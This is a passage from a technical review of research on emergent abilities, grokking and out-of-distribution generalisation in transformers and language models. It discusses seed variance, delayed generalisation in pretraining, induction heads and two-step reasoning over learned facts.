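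The evidence for the threshold also comes from a single training recipe. Pretraining losses from different text collections or tokenisers aren't comparable, so the value 2.2 can't be applied to other model families. Du and colleagues could not check the threshold on the public Pythia models, because even the largest was at chance on MMLU and GSM8K. Nor could they check it on Meta's LLaMA models, which had no public intermediate checkpoints. They applied continuous scores only to the two exam benchmarks. The probability of the correct option may also hide partial progress, because a model that has learned the fact but not how to answer with a letter will appear to be guessing.

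Berti and colleagues describe a more controlled result by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned them. The loss on held-out data, which has no threshold, changed abruptly with both model size and the share of biographies in the mixture. Berti and colleagues also cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models with matching loss behaved very differently on a downstream task. Pretraining loss is therefore useful for comparing models trained with the same recipe, but it is not enough to establish what a model can do.

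### Hundreds of runs at each size

Both sides of the dispute mostly relied on one training run per model size. Zhao and colleagues trained networks from 200 random seeds at each size, which is practical only for very small networks, and varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer separately. Their main task was adding long numbers. The networks received hints marking the position of each digit and wrote the answer backwards, starting with the units. They trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so success required a method that generalised to longer numbers.

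At many sizes the scores were bimodal, with one cluster of runs that handled the longer sums and another that largely failed. Whether a plot of accuracy against size shows a jump then depends on which cluster each run happens to land in. On a second task, counting from one number to another, Zhao and colleagues could pick one seed whose plot had a dramatic jump and another whose plot was close to a straight line. (Using the same seed at two sizes doesn't make the runs related, because the initial weights are different anyway.)

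The chance of success changed gradually with model size, even though the most common score on the addition task jumped at a certain size. The share of runs above 20% accuracy rose steadily, and so did the average score of those runs. The one exception was the step from two layers to three.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of success at four successive sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, that successful runs score 90% and that failed runs score zero. The average score then rises evenly from 18% to 72%, but a researcher who trains one network at each size will see a single clean jump from failure to success about 54% of the time. The jump is most likely to come between the second and third sizes, but it comes elsewhere in more than half of those cases. Anyone trying to forecast the size at which the ability appears would therefore be predicting a chance outcome whose odds change with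 size.

The runs still fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues rescored every network with a continuous measure, so the clusters don't come from exact match. The new score took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged these losses over all the test sums. They used the highest loss because a single wrong digit makes the answer to a long sum wrong but barely changes its average loss.

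Highly successful runs did appear suddenly once the network had three layers or two attention heads, which suggests that the task needs a minimum capacity. On the counting task, one-layer networks of any width never managed sequences longer than those they had trained on, although they were almost perfect at the trained lengths. These results give some support to the idea that abilities need a minimum network size. But the minimum is well below the size at which most runs succeed, so a jump in a single-run plot is a poor guide to it.

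On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose again as the networks got wider. It fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, which the average alone would not show. Accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout.

### The same test on a pretrained language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a public model with half a billion parameters. In each copy, they replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then continued training all the weights on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions, and tested each copy on MMLU.

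With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. With 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25% or above. Guessing among four options gives a score of 25%. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did this at 10%, so increasing the model's size had a similar effect to increasing the share of MMLU questions.

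The split remained here, too, when performance was measured with a continuous score. At the 10% mixture, a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution of MMLU losses (p < 0.001). At 5%, the losses separated low-scoring clusters that had looked identical on accuracy. The overall training loss, by contrast, formed a single smooth peak across seeds, so monitoring it would not have revealed that the copies were ending up with different abilities.

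A model that picked letters at random would score 25%, so a copy scoring near zero is failing to give valid answers at all. The gap between the clusters therefore comes mostly from relearning the multiple-choice format, and partly from recovering knowledge. Many benchmark jumps may well arise this way, but the result gives little evidence about whether knowledge or reasoning appears suddenly. The copies also shared nearly all of their pretrained weights, so the experiment can't show whether fully independent pretraining runs might vary more, or in other ways.

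Zhao and colleagues found clusters in a third setting, without long answers or answer formats. They trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions. For "the dog that can't swim does bark", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, giving "does the dog that can't swim bark?". A cruder rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, giving "can't the dog that swim does bark?". All the question examples in the training data fitted both rules. Networks with three layers scored around 70% on test sentences that only the correct rule gets right, apparently without following either rule consistently. Networks with six layers behaved consistently, with most of the 80 seeds scoring 100% and some scoring zero.

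These clusters, too, might partly reflect when training stopped. The addition networks trained for 30,000 steps without weight decay. If Power and colleagues had stopped training their division network after that many steps, it would have counted as a failure.

### What averages conceal

If individual models jump at different sizes, an average over many models should be smooth. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two snapshots of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. One covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, and the other covered 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues describe. Performance changed continuously with size, often in waves, and became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. On three of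 the harder ones, it declined.

This is evidence against the idea that every model acquires an ability at the same critical size, but it doesn't show that individual models improve smoothly. The leaderboard mixes models with different training data, architectures and amounts of training, which would blur any jump that depends on these factors. Sun and Wang's statistical method is also designed to fit smooth curves, so it could reveal a steep rise but not a true break.

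Averages can also hide jumps within a single network. If a network learns 100 equally important skills one after another, each in a sudden step that takes 1% of training, its average loss will fall in an almost straight line. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such steps in a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters as it learned to add three-digit numbers, which requires skills such as carrying a 1 from the previous column.

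They first grouped output tokens whose losses fell at similar times. This separated the digit positions fairly well, but no group consisted mainly of sums that needed a carry. A token can depend on several skills, and its loss curve combines their effects. They therefore found, at regular intervals during training, the directions in weight space along which the loss curved most sharply. For each token, they estimated how much of the change in loss came from the network's movement along each direction. They did this by multiplying the slope in that direction by the distance moved and correcting for curvature. When they grouped tokens by their loss curves for individual directions, carries made up 97% of one group, compared with at most 51% under the simpler method.

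In more than a third of the new groups, the loss curves bent most strongly after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. Kangaslahti and colleagues call these hidden breakthroughs. Grouping by ordinary loss curves found no hidden breakthroughs. Every curve bends most strongly somewhere, so this measure shows that something was still changing late in training but can't show that the change was abrupt. The evidence for abruptness is the shape of the plotted curves.

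Using the same method, Kangaslahti and colleagues found groups in a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they examined, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The total loss on such a group usually stayed smooth even when its loss along one direction dropped suddenly, so a test of the model's behaviour might not have shown a jump. They tried the method only on small models, because it needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of computation. The jumps they describe also occur over training time, not between models of different sizes.

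## Does delayed generalisation happen when large language models are pretrained?

The original definition of grokking assumes a fixed training set that the network fits completely and a test set from the same task. Large language model pretraining has neither, so researchers looking for grokking there must first decide what would count as grokking.

### Why the original definition does not carry over

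Power and colleagues trained their network repeatedly on the same few thousand examples, whereas a large language model is trained on most of its text about once. Each batch is new to the model when its loss is computed, because the weights are updated on that batch only afterwards. During a single pass, the training loss is therefore a loss on unseen text. It can't fall towards zero while the loss on similar unseen text stays high, so the gap that defines grokking doesn't appear.

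Some pretraining data contains repetition, which can harm performance. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes double descent in language models, in which test performance worsens and then improves. At the worst point, the models were also much poorer at copying from earlier text.

Pretraining data also mix many domains. A model may predict ordinary prose well long before it can follow a proof, and a loss curve averaged across domains would not show this. Finally, developers train the model to predict the next token but test it on maths problems, programming tasks and exam questions. A lower loss on web pages about algebra needn't mean that the model can solve an equation.

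### Ten checkpoints of one model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2026), in *Grokking in Pretraining?*, adapted the definition and looked for grokking in a realistic pretraining run. They studied OLMoE, a public mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and passes each token to only a few of them.

They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1.1 million. In each of four domains (mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry), they used 10,000 samples of OLMoE's pretraining text and 10,000 test samples from a benchmark. A text counts as memorised from the earliest checkpoint t at which two conditions hold, provided that they also hold at every later checkpoint:

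ℓ(t) ≤ ε and |ℓ(t) − ℓ(T)| ≤ δ

Here ℓ is the average loss per token on that text, and T is the final checkpoint. The loss must be low and already close to its final value. The appendices to an earlier version of the study, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025), report that δ was fixed at 0.05 and that ε was chosen separately for each domain, so that 20 to 25% of the texts would count as memorised before the final checkpoint.

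Because the raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly, Li and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a copy of each one on questions and answers before testing it. They also removed the 10% of test samples that a detection method rated most likely to have been in the pretraining data. They counted a test question as generalised from the earliest checkpoint after which the answers stayed correct, allowing at most one later error and requiring an average accuracy above 0.8.

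They then put texts memorised at the same checkpoint into a training group, and questions that became stable at the same checkpoint into a test group. To pair the groups, they used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They calculated the average similarity between every training group and every test group, and chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. These are the four pairs they show, all from mathematics:

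| Texts memorised at step | Matched questions stable at step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Li and colleagues call this local grokking. They found that memorisation and generalisation happened at different times for different groups, with no single moment when the model had memorised most of its data or a later one when it generalised on most of the tests. The groups memorised later, which Li and colleagues regard as harder, took longer to generalise. Benchmark scores in maths and code began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many more texts than it needed for common sense and chemistry.

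### Low loss on text the model has not yet seen

The word "memorised" is hard to justify here. At step 5,000, OLMoE had completed less than half a percent of its training up to the last of the ten checkpoints. If its training texts came in random order, it had seen almost none of the texts classed as "memorised" at that step. It predicted them well because it had learned from other texts, which is generalisation in the ordinary sense. Even at step 370,000, it would have seen only about a third of its data.

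Li and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that the loss on a text may converge before the model trains on it, that such "memorisation" comes from combining what the model has already learned, and that earlier work might have counted it as generalisation. They distinguish it from the ability to do new tasks. The distinction is reasonable, but it changes the finding. The delay in the table is between predicting mathematical text well and answering mathematical questions correctly, and neither has to involve memorisation.

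The loss values support the same conclusion. To test how much their thresholds mattered, Li and colleagues set ε between 1.5 and 2.0 for the chemistry texts. At a loss of 2.0, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%, whereas a text that it could recite would have a loss close to zero.

A better test of memorisation would compare the model's loss on each text just before and just after training on it, or compare its loss on training texts with its loss on similar texts from outside the corpus. Li and colleagues collected outside texts, but used them only to check whether the loss on them tracked benchmark scores.

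### A jump built into the groups

The selection rules produce much of the grokking-like shape in their plots, where a flat training loss is followed by a steep rise in test accuracy. A text enters a training group only if its loss stays within 0.05 of its final value from then on, so the group's loss curve has to be flat. A question enters a test group at the start of its run of correct answers. The model must have answered it incorrectly at the previous checkpoint, or it would have entered an earlier group. The accuracy of every test group therefore jumps from zero at the checkpoint where the group begins.

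A model that learns nothing would show the same jump. Suppose it guesses at random on 10,000 yes-or-no questions at each of ten checkpoints, and the rule allows no later errors. By chance, about 625 of the questions will be wrong at the seventh checkpoint and right at the last three. Its accuracy on this group will be about 50% up to the sixth checkpoint, 0% at the seventh and 100% from the eighth. For OLMoE, the eighth checkpoint is step 855,000, where the last test group in the table becomes stable.

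OLMoE did more than guess at random, and its benchmark scores did improve, but the steepness of the grouped curves is not evidence that the improvement was sudden. One remedy would be to fine-tune each checkpoint twice, form the groups from one set of answers and plot the accuracy of the other. Jumps that came only from lucky guesses would then disappear.

The selection rules don't guarantee the delays, because the matching ignores time. However, Li and colleagues concentrated on the groups memorised earliest, which are the most likely to be matched with a later test group by chance. If there were one training group and one test group at each of the first nine checkpoints, a random matching would give all four of the earliest training groups a positive delay about one time in five. The trend towards longer delays is somewhat more persuasive, because groups memorised later have less time left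 to show a long delay. Still, the trend is based on four pairs from one domain of one training run, and "harder" here means little more than "memorised later".

The timing is also coarse. *OLMoE* (2025) reports a checkpoint release every 5,000 steps, but most neighbouring pairs of the ten checkpoints used here have 23 unused ones between them. The shortest delay in the table spans a single interval, so the true delay could be anywhere from almost zero to 125,000 steps.

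So the study gives decent evidence that a language model learns different material at different times, and that it can become good at predicting text in a domain well before it becomes good at answering questions about that domain. It gives little evidence of a switch from memorising to generalising. The rest of the study looks for that switch in the paths that texts take through the experts. Whether the switch appears there is a separate question from whether the test curves jump.

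### An abrupt change: the formation of induction heads

Pretraining includes at least one well-documented abrupt change, when models develop induction heads, which let them copy from earlier in a text. If a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and the word "Dr" appears again some paragraphs later, a model with an induction head will predict "Okafor", even if the name never occurred in its training data.

The circuit needs two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "Okafor" records that "Dr" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Dr" finds that position and copies the token from it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues argue that these heads also play a large part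 in a model's general ability to pick up a task from its prompt, called in-context learning.

Random sequences make a good test of copying because a model can't have memorised them. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured how much better models predict a random sequence when it is repeated, using five sets of public Pythia checkpoints from models with 70 to 410 million parameters. After about 1.07 billion training tokens, repetition lowered the loss by 0.022 nats (natural-logarithm units), which corresponds to a 2% higher probability for the correct token. At the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, it lowered the loss by 9.7 nats, which corresponds to a probability about 16,000 times higher. A separate score for induction heads rose from 0.019 to 0.93 between the same two checkpoints.

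The copying advantage is a continuous score, so exact-match scoring can't explain this jump. But the checkpoints limit how sharp one can say it was. The second one comes after twice as much training as the first, so the rise might have taken half of the training time up to that point. Howe found the same problem, in a worse form, in two other public model families:

| Model family | Checkpoint before the rise | Copying advantage there | Checkpoint after the rise |
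|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion tokens | 0.022 nats | 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo | 8 billion tokens | 0.71 nats | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion tokens | −0.14 nats | 21 billion tokens |

For OLMo and OLMo-2, "after the rise" means the first checkpoint above a threshold of 2 nats. The gap in OLMo-2 covers a twentyfold increase in training, so the change could have been sudden or slow. OLMo's rise was already partly complete at 8 billion tokens, when the model assigned about twice as high a probability to repeated tokens, so it did not happen in a single jump from zero.

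Part of the circuit was also in place before copying worked. In Pythia, the score for previous-token heads had reached 0.37, about ten times its starting level, by 1.07 billion tokens. Previous-token heads also developed before copying in both OLMo families. Copying can therefore change abruptly even when the network has made earlier progress internally, as in the modular addition experiments.

All five Pythia sets made the jump in the same interval. Howe notes that they share a batch size and context length, which other researchers have linked to the timing. But the interval spans a billion tokens, so the sets could easily have jumped at different points within it, and Baherwani and colleagues found large differences between Pythia seeds on a task of continuing repeated numbers. The change also does not always last. In the smallest Pythia model, the induction score later fell from 0.93 to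 0.36.

The formation of induction heads is a fairly abrupt onset of generalisation, since the jump is large and the test sequences are new. But it happens very early in pretraining, and no evidence suggests that the models had first fitted their training data by memorising it. It therefore shows that pretraining can produce sudden changes, but not that it produces the long delays seen in grokking.

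### Copying long after the loss has levelled off

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, reported a long delay in copying. They trained transformers with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens of text, using three seeds. Each test prompt contained 50 short strings of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model had to copy that string's last six tokens from earlier in the prompt.

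The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens. Copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion. When Lv and colleagues halved or doubled the batch size, the models still learned to copy after about 38,000 weight updates, despite having trained on very different amounts of text. A higher learning rate made the surge happen earlier. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, moved it from 15 to 10 billion tokens. Weight decay raised the final accuracy.

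Lv and colleagues take these similarities as evidence that copying is a special case of grokking. They also found that induction heads formed in shallow layers before deeper ones, and they compare this order with earlier work on grokked networks.

The comparison is weak at the start of the delay, because a loss that levels off during a single pass through the data doesn't show that the model has memorised anything, as the OLMoE study also illustrates. In their replies to reviewers, Lv and colleagues accept that training loss is a poor guide here, since it keeps falling as the model improves at things other than copying. They offer instead a score for how well the model uses earlier context, which stopped improving after about 4,000 steps, or 1.85 billion tokens. They infer that copying on the training data stopped improving long before copying of random strings did.

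That more closely resembles a gap between training and test performance. But it compares natural text with random strings, so the delay may reflect how much harder the test is. A model can use context well in ordinary prose and still be unable to pick one random string out of 50.

Exact-match scoring may also have sharpened the surge, since an answer counts only if all six tokens are right. If errors were independent, a model that copied 90% of tokens correctly would complete only 53% of the endings. Lv and colleagues did not publish a per-token score for the same test, so it is hard to say how much of the surge would remain under that measure.

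Their surge came at 15 billion tokens, whereas the Pythia models could copy repeated random sequences by 2.1 billion. The comparison is rough because the models and training settings differ. The two tests also require different abilities, and there is probably no single point in training at which every test would show that a model has started learning to copy.

### When copying gives the wrong answer

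A much slower change happens later in pretraining. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a task in which copying the nearest example leads to a wrong answer. Each prompt gives invented words endings that mark size and number. For instance, -or might mean "big", -um "one" and -nak "many". The prompt shows three of the four combinations and asks for the fourth with a new word. For "big" and "many" with the word "wug", the correct answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the ending of the most similar example, "big" and "one", answers "wug-or-um".

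Yang and colleagues tested what determined a model's answer by blocking its attention to one part of the prompt at a time and measuring how far its preference between the two answers shifted. Early in the training of OLMo-2-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, blocking the ending in the similar example had by far the larger effect. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested value ("many") became more important.

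Accuracy improved much later. On a four-option version of the task, the model reached chance accuracy only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a second set of questions. At about 3.6 trillion, it started to write the correct form without being given options. Long before that, it could apply each ending separately and produce combinations shown in the prompt.

This delay lasts more than a trillion tokens in a fairly large model and is unrelated to fitting a training set. The change in what the model attends to was measured in the same prompts as the accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on pairing different kinds of data. But the development is slow, and more staged than sudden.

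Not every model goes through this transition. Of 16 other public training series, only four clearly passed the accuracy criterion. Two of them, OLMo-3 and Comma, showed the same order of events throughout, but in an older OLMo run the change of control became permanent only after accuracy had started to improve. When Yang and colleagues trained a model directly on the task, the two changes happened together or accuracy improved first. The long delay therefore seems to depend on ordinary pretraining data, which rarely reward this skill directly.

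Yang and colleagues tested whether a tendency to copy was blocking an ability the model already had. They continued training a smaller model, with 360 million parameters, while penalising attention to the misleading ending in ten heads that favoured copying. Those heads almost stopped attending to it, but the model still never produced the missing form. Models did learn to produce it when trained on synthetic documents containing definitions of endings followed by questions about them.

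### A long run that never generalised

None of these pretraining runs used the small, repeatedly seen training set that grokking originally required. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained small GPT-style transformers this way on 196 additions and subtractions with the digits 0 to 9. They withheld only 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5, and asked each network every withheld question ten times.

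The smallest network, with about 1,460 parameters, got all 40 withheld additions right. Networks with 5,260, 19,940 and 10.6 million parameters got none right, although they answered the training sums perfectly. The 5,260-parameter network briefly solved a couple of the withheld additions early in training and then lost the ability, which is the reverse of grokking.

Barron and White then trained the largest network for 1.5 million steps, 50 times as long as before, to see whether it would eventually grok. It still got 0 out of 40. They conclude that memorisation can be a stable end state in larger networks, not just a phase before generalisation.

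The result shows that extra training doesn't guarantee grokking, but it is weak evidence that model size prevents it, because it comes from one run and four sums, all involving the same two digits. The training settings matter even more. The learning rate was lowered to one millionth, while weight decay stayed at 0.1. In the standard optimiser for this kind of code, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the product of these two numbers, so a weight that did nothing useful would lose only about 14% of its size over the entire run. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, such a weight halved roughly every 700 steps. If weight decay has to clear away memorised answers, it had very little opportunity to do so in 1.5 million steps at these settings.

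The smallest network's success was also narrow. When Barron and White tested it on problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single-digit numbers, it got none of the additions right and fewer than 5% of the subtractions.

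## Is generalisation one property, or does it differ from task to task?

The smallest network in Barron and White's experiment answered all 40 withheld additions correctly but failed every addition that involved larger numbers. Whether it had generalised depends on the test. The withheld sums were of the same kind as the training sums, so that test was in-distribution. The larger numbers made the other test out-of-distribution, meaning that its examples differed systematically from the training examples.

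Out-of-distribution tests can differ from the training data in several ways. Some use longer inputs, like the longer sums in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments. Others combine familiar parts in new ways, for instance by requiring a network to connect two facts that appeared only separately in training. Others switch domain, for instance from web text to exam questions. A network can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. When it passes several, it may pass them at very different points in training, much as OLMoE's scores began to rise at different times in different subjects.

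### Facts that a network knows but cannot combine

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on two artificial tasks, composition and comparison, and found that generalisation differed between them.

Composition means chaining two facts. A network that has learned "Mara's employer is Tolvex" and "Tolvex's home city is Riga" should be able to complete "the home city of Mara's employer is". The experiment's facts were random links between 2,000 invented entities, with 20 facts about each, or 40,000 in total. The network trained on every fact by itself. It also trained on two-step questions that used only 95% of the facts (the practised facts). The other 5% (the isolated facts) never appeared in a two-step question during training. The main run used 7.2 two-step questions per practised fact, about 274,000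 altogether.

The network got over 99% of its training examples right by about step 14,000, but until then it had never scored above 9.2% on new questions that combined practised facts. It approached a perfect score on these after roughly 50 times as many steps. It scored zero on questions that combined two isolated facts, and showed no sign of improvement after 2 million steps.

The comparison task gave a different result. Each of 1,000 entities had 20 attributes, such as age, with 20 possible values per attribute. The network had to work out which of two entities had the higher value for an attribute, or whether they were equal. This time, 10% of the facts were isolated. The network again generalised only after long training, but it learned to compare isolated facts as well as practised ones.

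Wang and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the network had to deduce some unseen values from comparisons with other entities. It scored 99.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading language models of the time, scored at most 37.3%. That gap is mostly of historical interest, and the network had trained at length on facts that the language models received only in their prompts.

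### Where the network stores its facts

To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues examined the networks' intermediate states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They used the logit lens, which treats an intermediate state as the final one and shows the answer it would give. They also replaced individual states with those from a slightly different question to see which replacements changed the answer.

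In the composition task, the first five layers look up the first fact and pass on its result, called the bridge entity (Tolvex in the example). The last three layers combine the bridge with the second relation ("home city") to look up the second fact. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't use a fact stored only in the lower ones. The network therefore needs a second copy, in the upper layers, of any fact it uses in the second step. Training rewards the network for copying practised facts in this way, but never isolated ones. When Wang and colleagues tested questions about isolated facts, the fifth layer contained the right bridge and relation, but the upper layers had no copy of the second fact.

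In a comparison task, the lower layers look up both values at the same time and the upper layers compare them, so no chaining is needed. The network needs only one copy of each fact, and it can find isolated facts in the same place as practised ones.

This explanation implies that an isolated fact should cause errors only in the second step. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the two steps separately in a similar network. The network first learned to answer new questions about practised facts, and later, more slowly, questions with an isolated fact in the first step. It never learned to answer questions with an isolated fact in the second step. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second step of every training question but left them in the first, and the network failed on exactly the test questions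 that needed those facts in the second step. In a single training run, generalisation can therefore begin early on one test, later on another and never on a third.

### Using the same layers twice

If the network fails because its upper layers can't access facts stored in its lower ones, sharing weights between them should help. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the last four layers the same weights as the first four. The network then learned to combine isolated facts, although much later than those it had practised combining.

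Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, developed the idea further with a block of four layers that processes the input several times. With a single pass, which makes it an ordinary transformer, the network failed completely to combine isolated facts. With two passes it learned to do so after about 7,000 epochs, and with four passes after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as the two-pass version, never learned to. The looped network first memorised the training examples, then generalised to new combinations of practised facts. It began to combine isolated facts only after its accuracy on those new combinations was nearly perfect.

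Kohli and colleagues report that looping also let networks follow chains of facts with more steps than any in their training data, if the networks made more passes at test time. But too many passes made the answers worse, which limited how long the chains could be.

However, weight sharing has not made composition a fully general skill. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained weight-sharing transformers on the same kind of task, then trained them on 2,000 new facts. To prevent forgetting, they mixed in 8,000 old facts and the two-step questions built from them. The networks could immediately use a new fact in the first step of a question. When the second step required a new fact, they found the bridge but gave the wrong answer. Using new facts in the second step required either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts.

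### Changing how the data present the facts

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the standard architecture and changed the training data. A two-step question names an entity and then two relations, so the second relation comes later in the input than the relation in a single fact. They trained the network on every fact both in its normal form and with a meaningless placeholder that moved the relation to the second relation's position. On a smaller set of 200 entities, the network then fully learned to combine isolated facts, again after a long delay. Without the placeholder examples, its score on questions combining these facts stayed near zero.

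They also removed parts of the new training data to see which were necessary:

| Change to the training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Placeholder examples for isolated facts only | No generalisation to combinations of isolated facts |
| Placeholder examples for all practised facts and some isolated ones | Partial generalisation to combinations of isolated facts |
| Placeholder examples for all facts, but no two-step questions | No generalisation, even to new combinations of practised facts |

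In the full-size version of the task, placeholder examples for only some of the isolated facts did not help. The network apparently has to learn both the two-step method, from practised facts, and that isolated facts fit the same format. Adding placeholder examples makes the test easier in one respect, because the isolated facts no longer appear in an unfamiliar position. Weight sharing solves the original problem without these examples.

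Another proposal adds examples in which the network maps the bridge entity to itself. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) studies this method, and *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such examples are necessary for two-step reasoning in a simplified mathematical setting. They aren't necessary for transformers in general, since weight sharing and the placeholder format both worked without them. Venuto and Venuto found that, without any two-step questions, these examples did not produce generalisation on their more complex data.

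Adding data can also improve a network's score without teaching it the intended method. He and colleagues trained a network on questions that used each isolated fact in both the first and second steps, paired with practised facts. It learned to combine isolated facts within 300,000 training steps, compared with over a million without those questions. In both cases, it found the bridge before answering. When they added only the questions with isolated facts in the second step, the network showed the usual late rise in accuracy, but it did not reach its answers through a correctly recovered bridge. After learning new facts, it could not combine them with old ones, so its accuracy on the original test was a misleading guide to how it would handle new facts.

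*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) argues that data augmentation can also cause grokking on multi-step questions about the real world. He and colleagues' result is a reason to check the method as well as the accuracy when assessing such claims.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Large language models can fail in a similar way. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on invented facts about who had married whom and where each spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data included the two-step question "In which city was this person's spouse born?" For the other 243, they kept that question for the test.

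The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when allowed to write out their reasoning, but their accuracy was at chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models whose loss could be measured, the loss on the correct answers was about the same throughout training as the loss on answers shuffled between questions, so these models weren't making partial progress that accuracy, a threshold metric, would miss.

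The same models could, however, combine two invented facts without written reasoning if both appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one learned during pretraining. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Python, a model could often correctly answer who created that person's favourite language. The ability to combine facts therefore depends partly on how the model acquired them, and a model may be much less able to use a fact learned through fine-tuning than one given in its prompt.

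Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the location of the facts caused the failure. They trained the first fact of each pair into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second into higher ones, which should have put them in the right order, but the model still failed. This suggests that the explanation from small transformers is incomplete for language models. The result isn't conclusive, though, because the procedure also made the model worse at recalling single facts. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen after the very long training that small networks needed.

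### When the answer was already in the training text

A model can also answer two-step questions about real people and places correctly without combining the two facts. It may have read the answer during pretraining, or seen the first and last entities together so often that it doesn't need to identify the entity linking them. Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that such memorisation explains much, but not all, of language models' success on these questions when they answer without written reasoning. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues try to prevent such shortcuts by excluding questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in the training data.

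How much a model gains from memorisation also depends on the task. Kohli and colleagues describe an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues, who pretrained looped language models on 250 billion tokens of text. Compared with ordinary models that applied the same number of layers, the looped models had a stronger tendency towards reasoning but were worse at memorisation and at predicting text. The looped models could therefore look better on a test of reasoning and worse on a test of factual recall, a difference that a single generalisation score would hide.

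### Equal scores from different rules

An ordinary test set of new examples can fail to distinguish networks that have learned very different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and trained on the same dataset, MNLI, differing only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

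A model can get much of MNLI right with the crude rule that one sentence implies another if the second contains only words from the first. But "the nurse thanked the pilot" doesn't imply "the pilot thanked the nurse". McCoy and colleagues used a second dataset, HANS, with many examples where this rule gives the wrong answer.

| Test | Lowest accuracy among the 100 copies | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
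| New MNLI examples | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS examples where the word-overlap rule fails | 5% | 55% |
| HANS examples with subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% |

On average, any two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the new MNLI examples. A developer could not have told from their MNLI scores that some of them ignored the difference between subject and object. Even the best copies were not very good at using this difference, given that chance accuracy on HANS is 50%. Saying that they relied less on word overlap would be more accurate than saying that they had mastered grammar.

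Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined where these copies ended up among all the possible settings of the weights. They took two trained copies, A and B, and tested the mixtures

αA + (1 − α)B

as α went from 0 to 1. Between two copies that relied heavily on word overlap, the loss on new MNLI examples stayed low. The same was true between two copies that relied on it less. Between one of each kind, the loss rose and then fell again, which suggests that the two groups lay in separate basins. They found similar groups among models that they had trained to recognise paraphrases.

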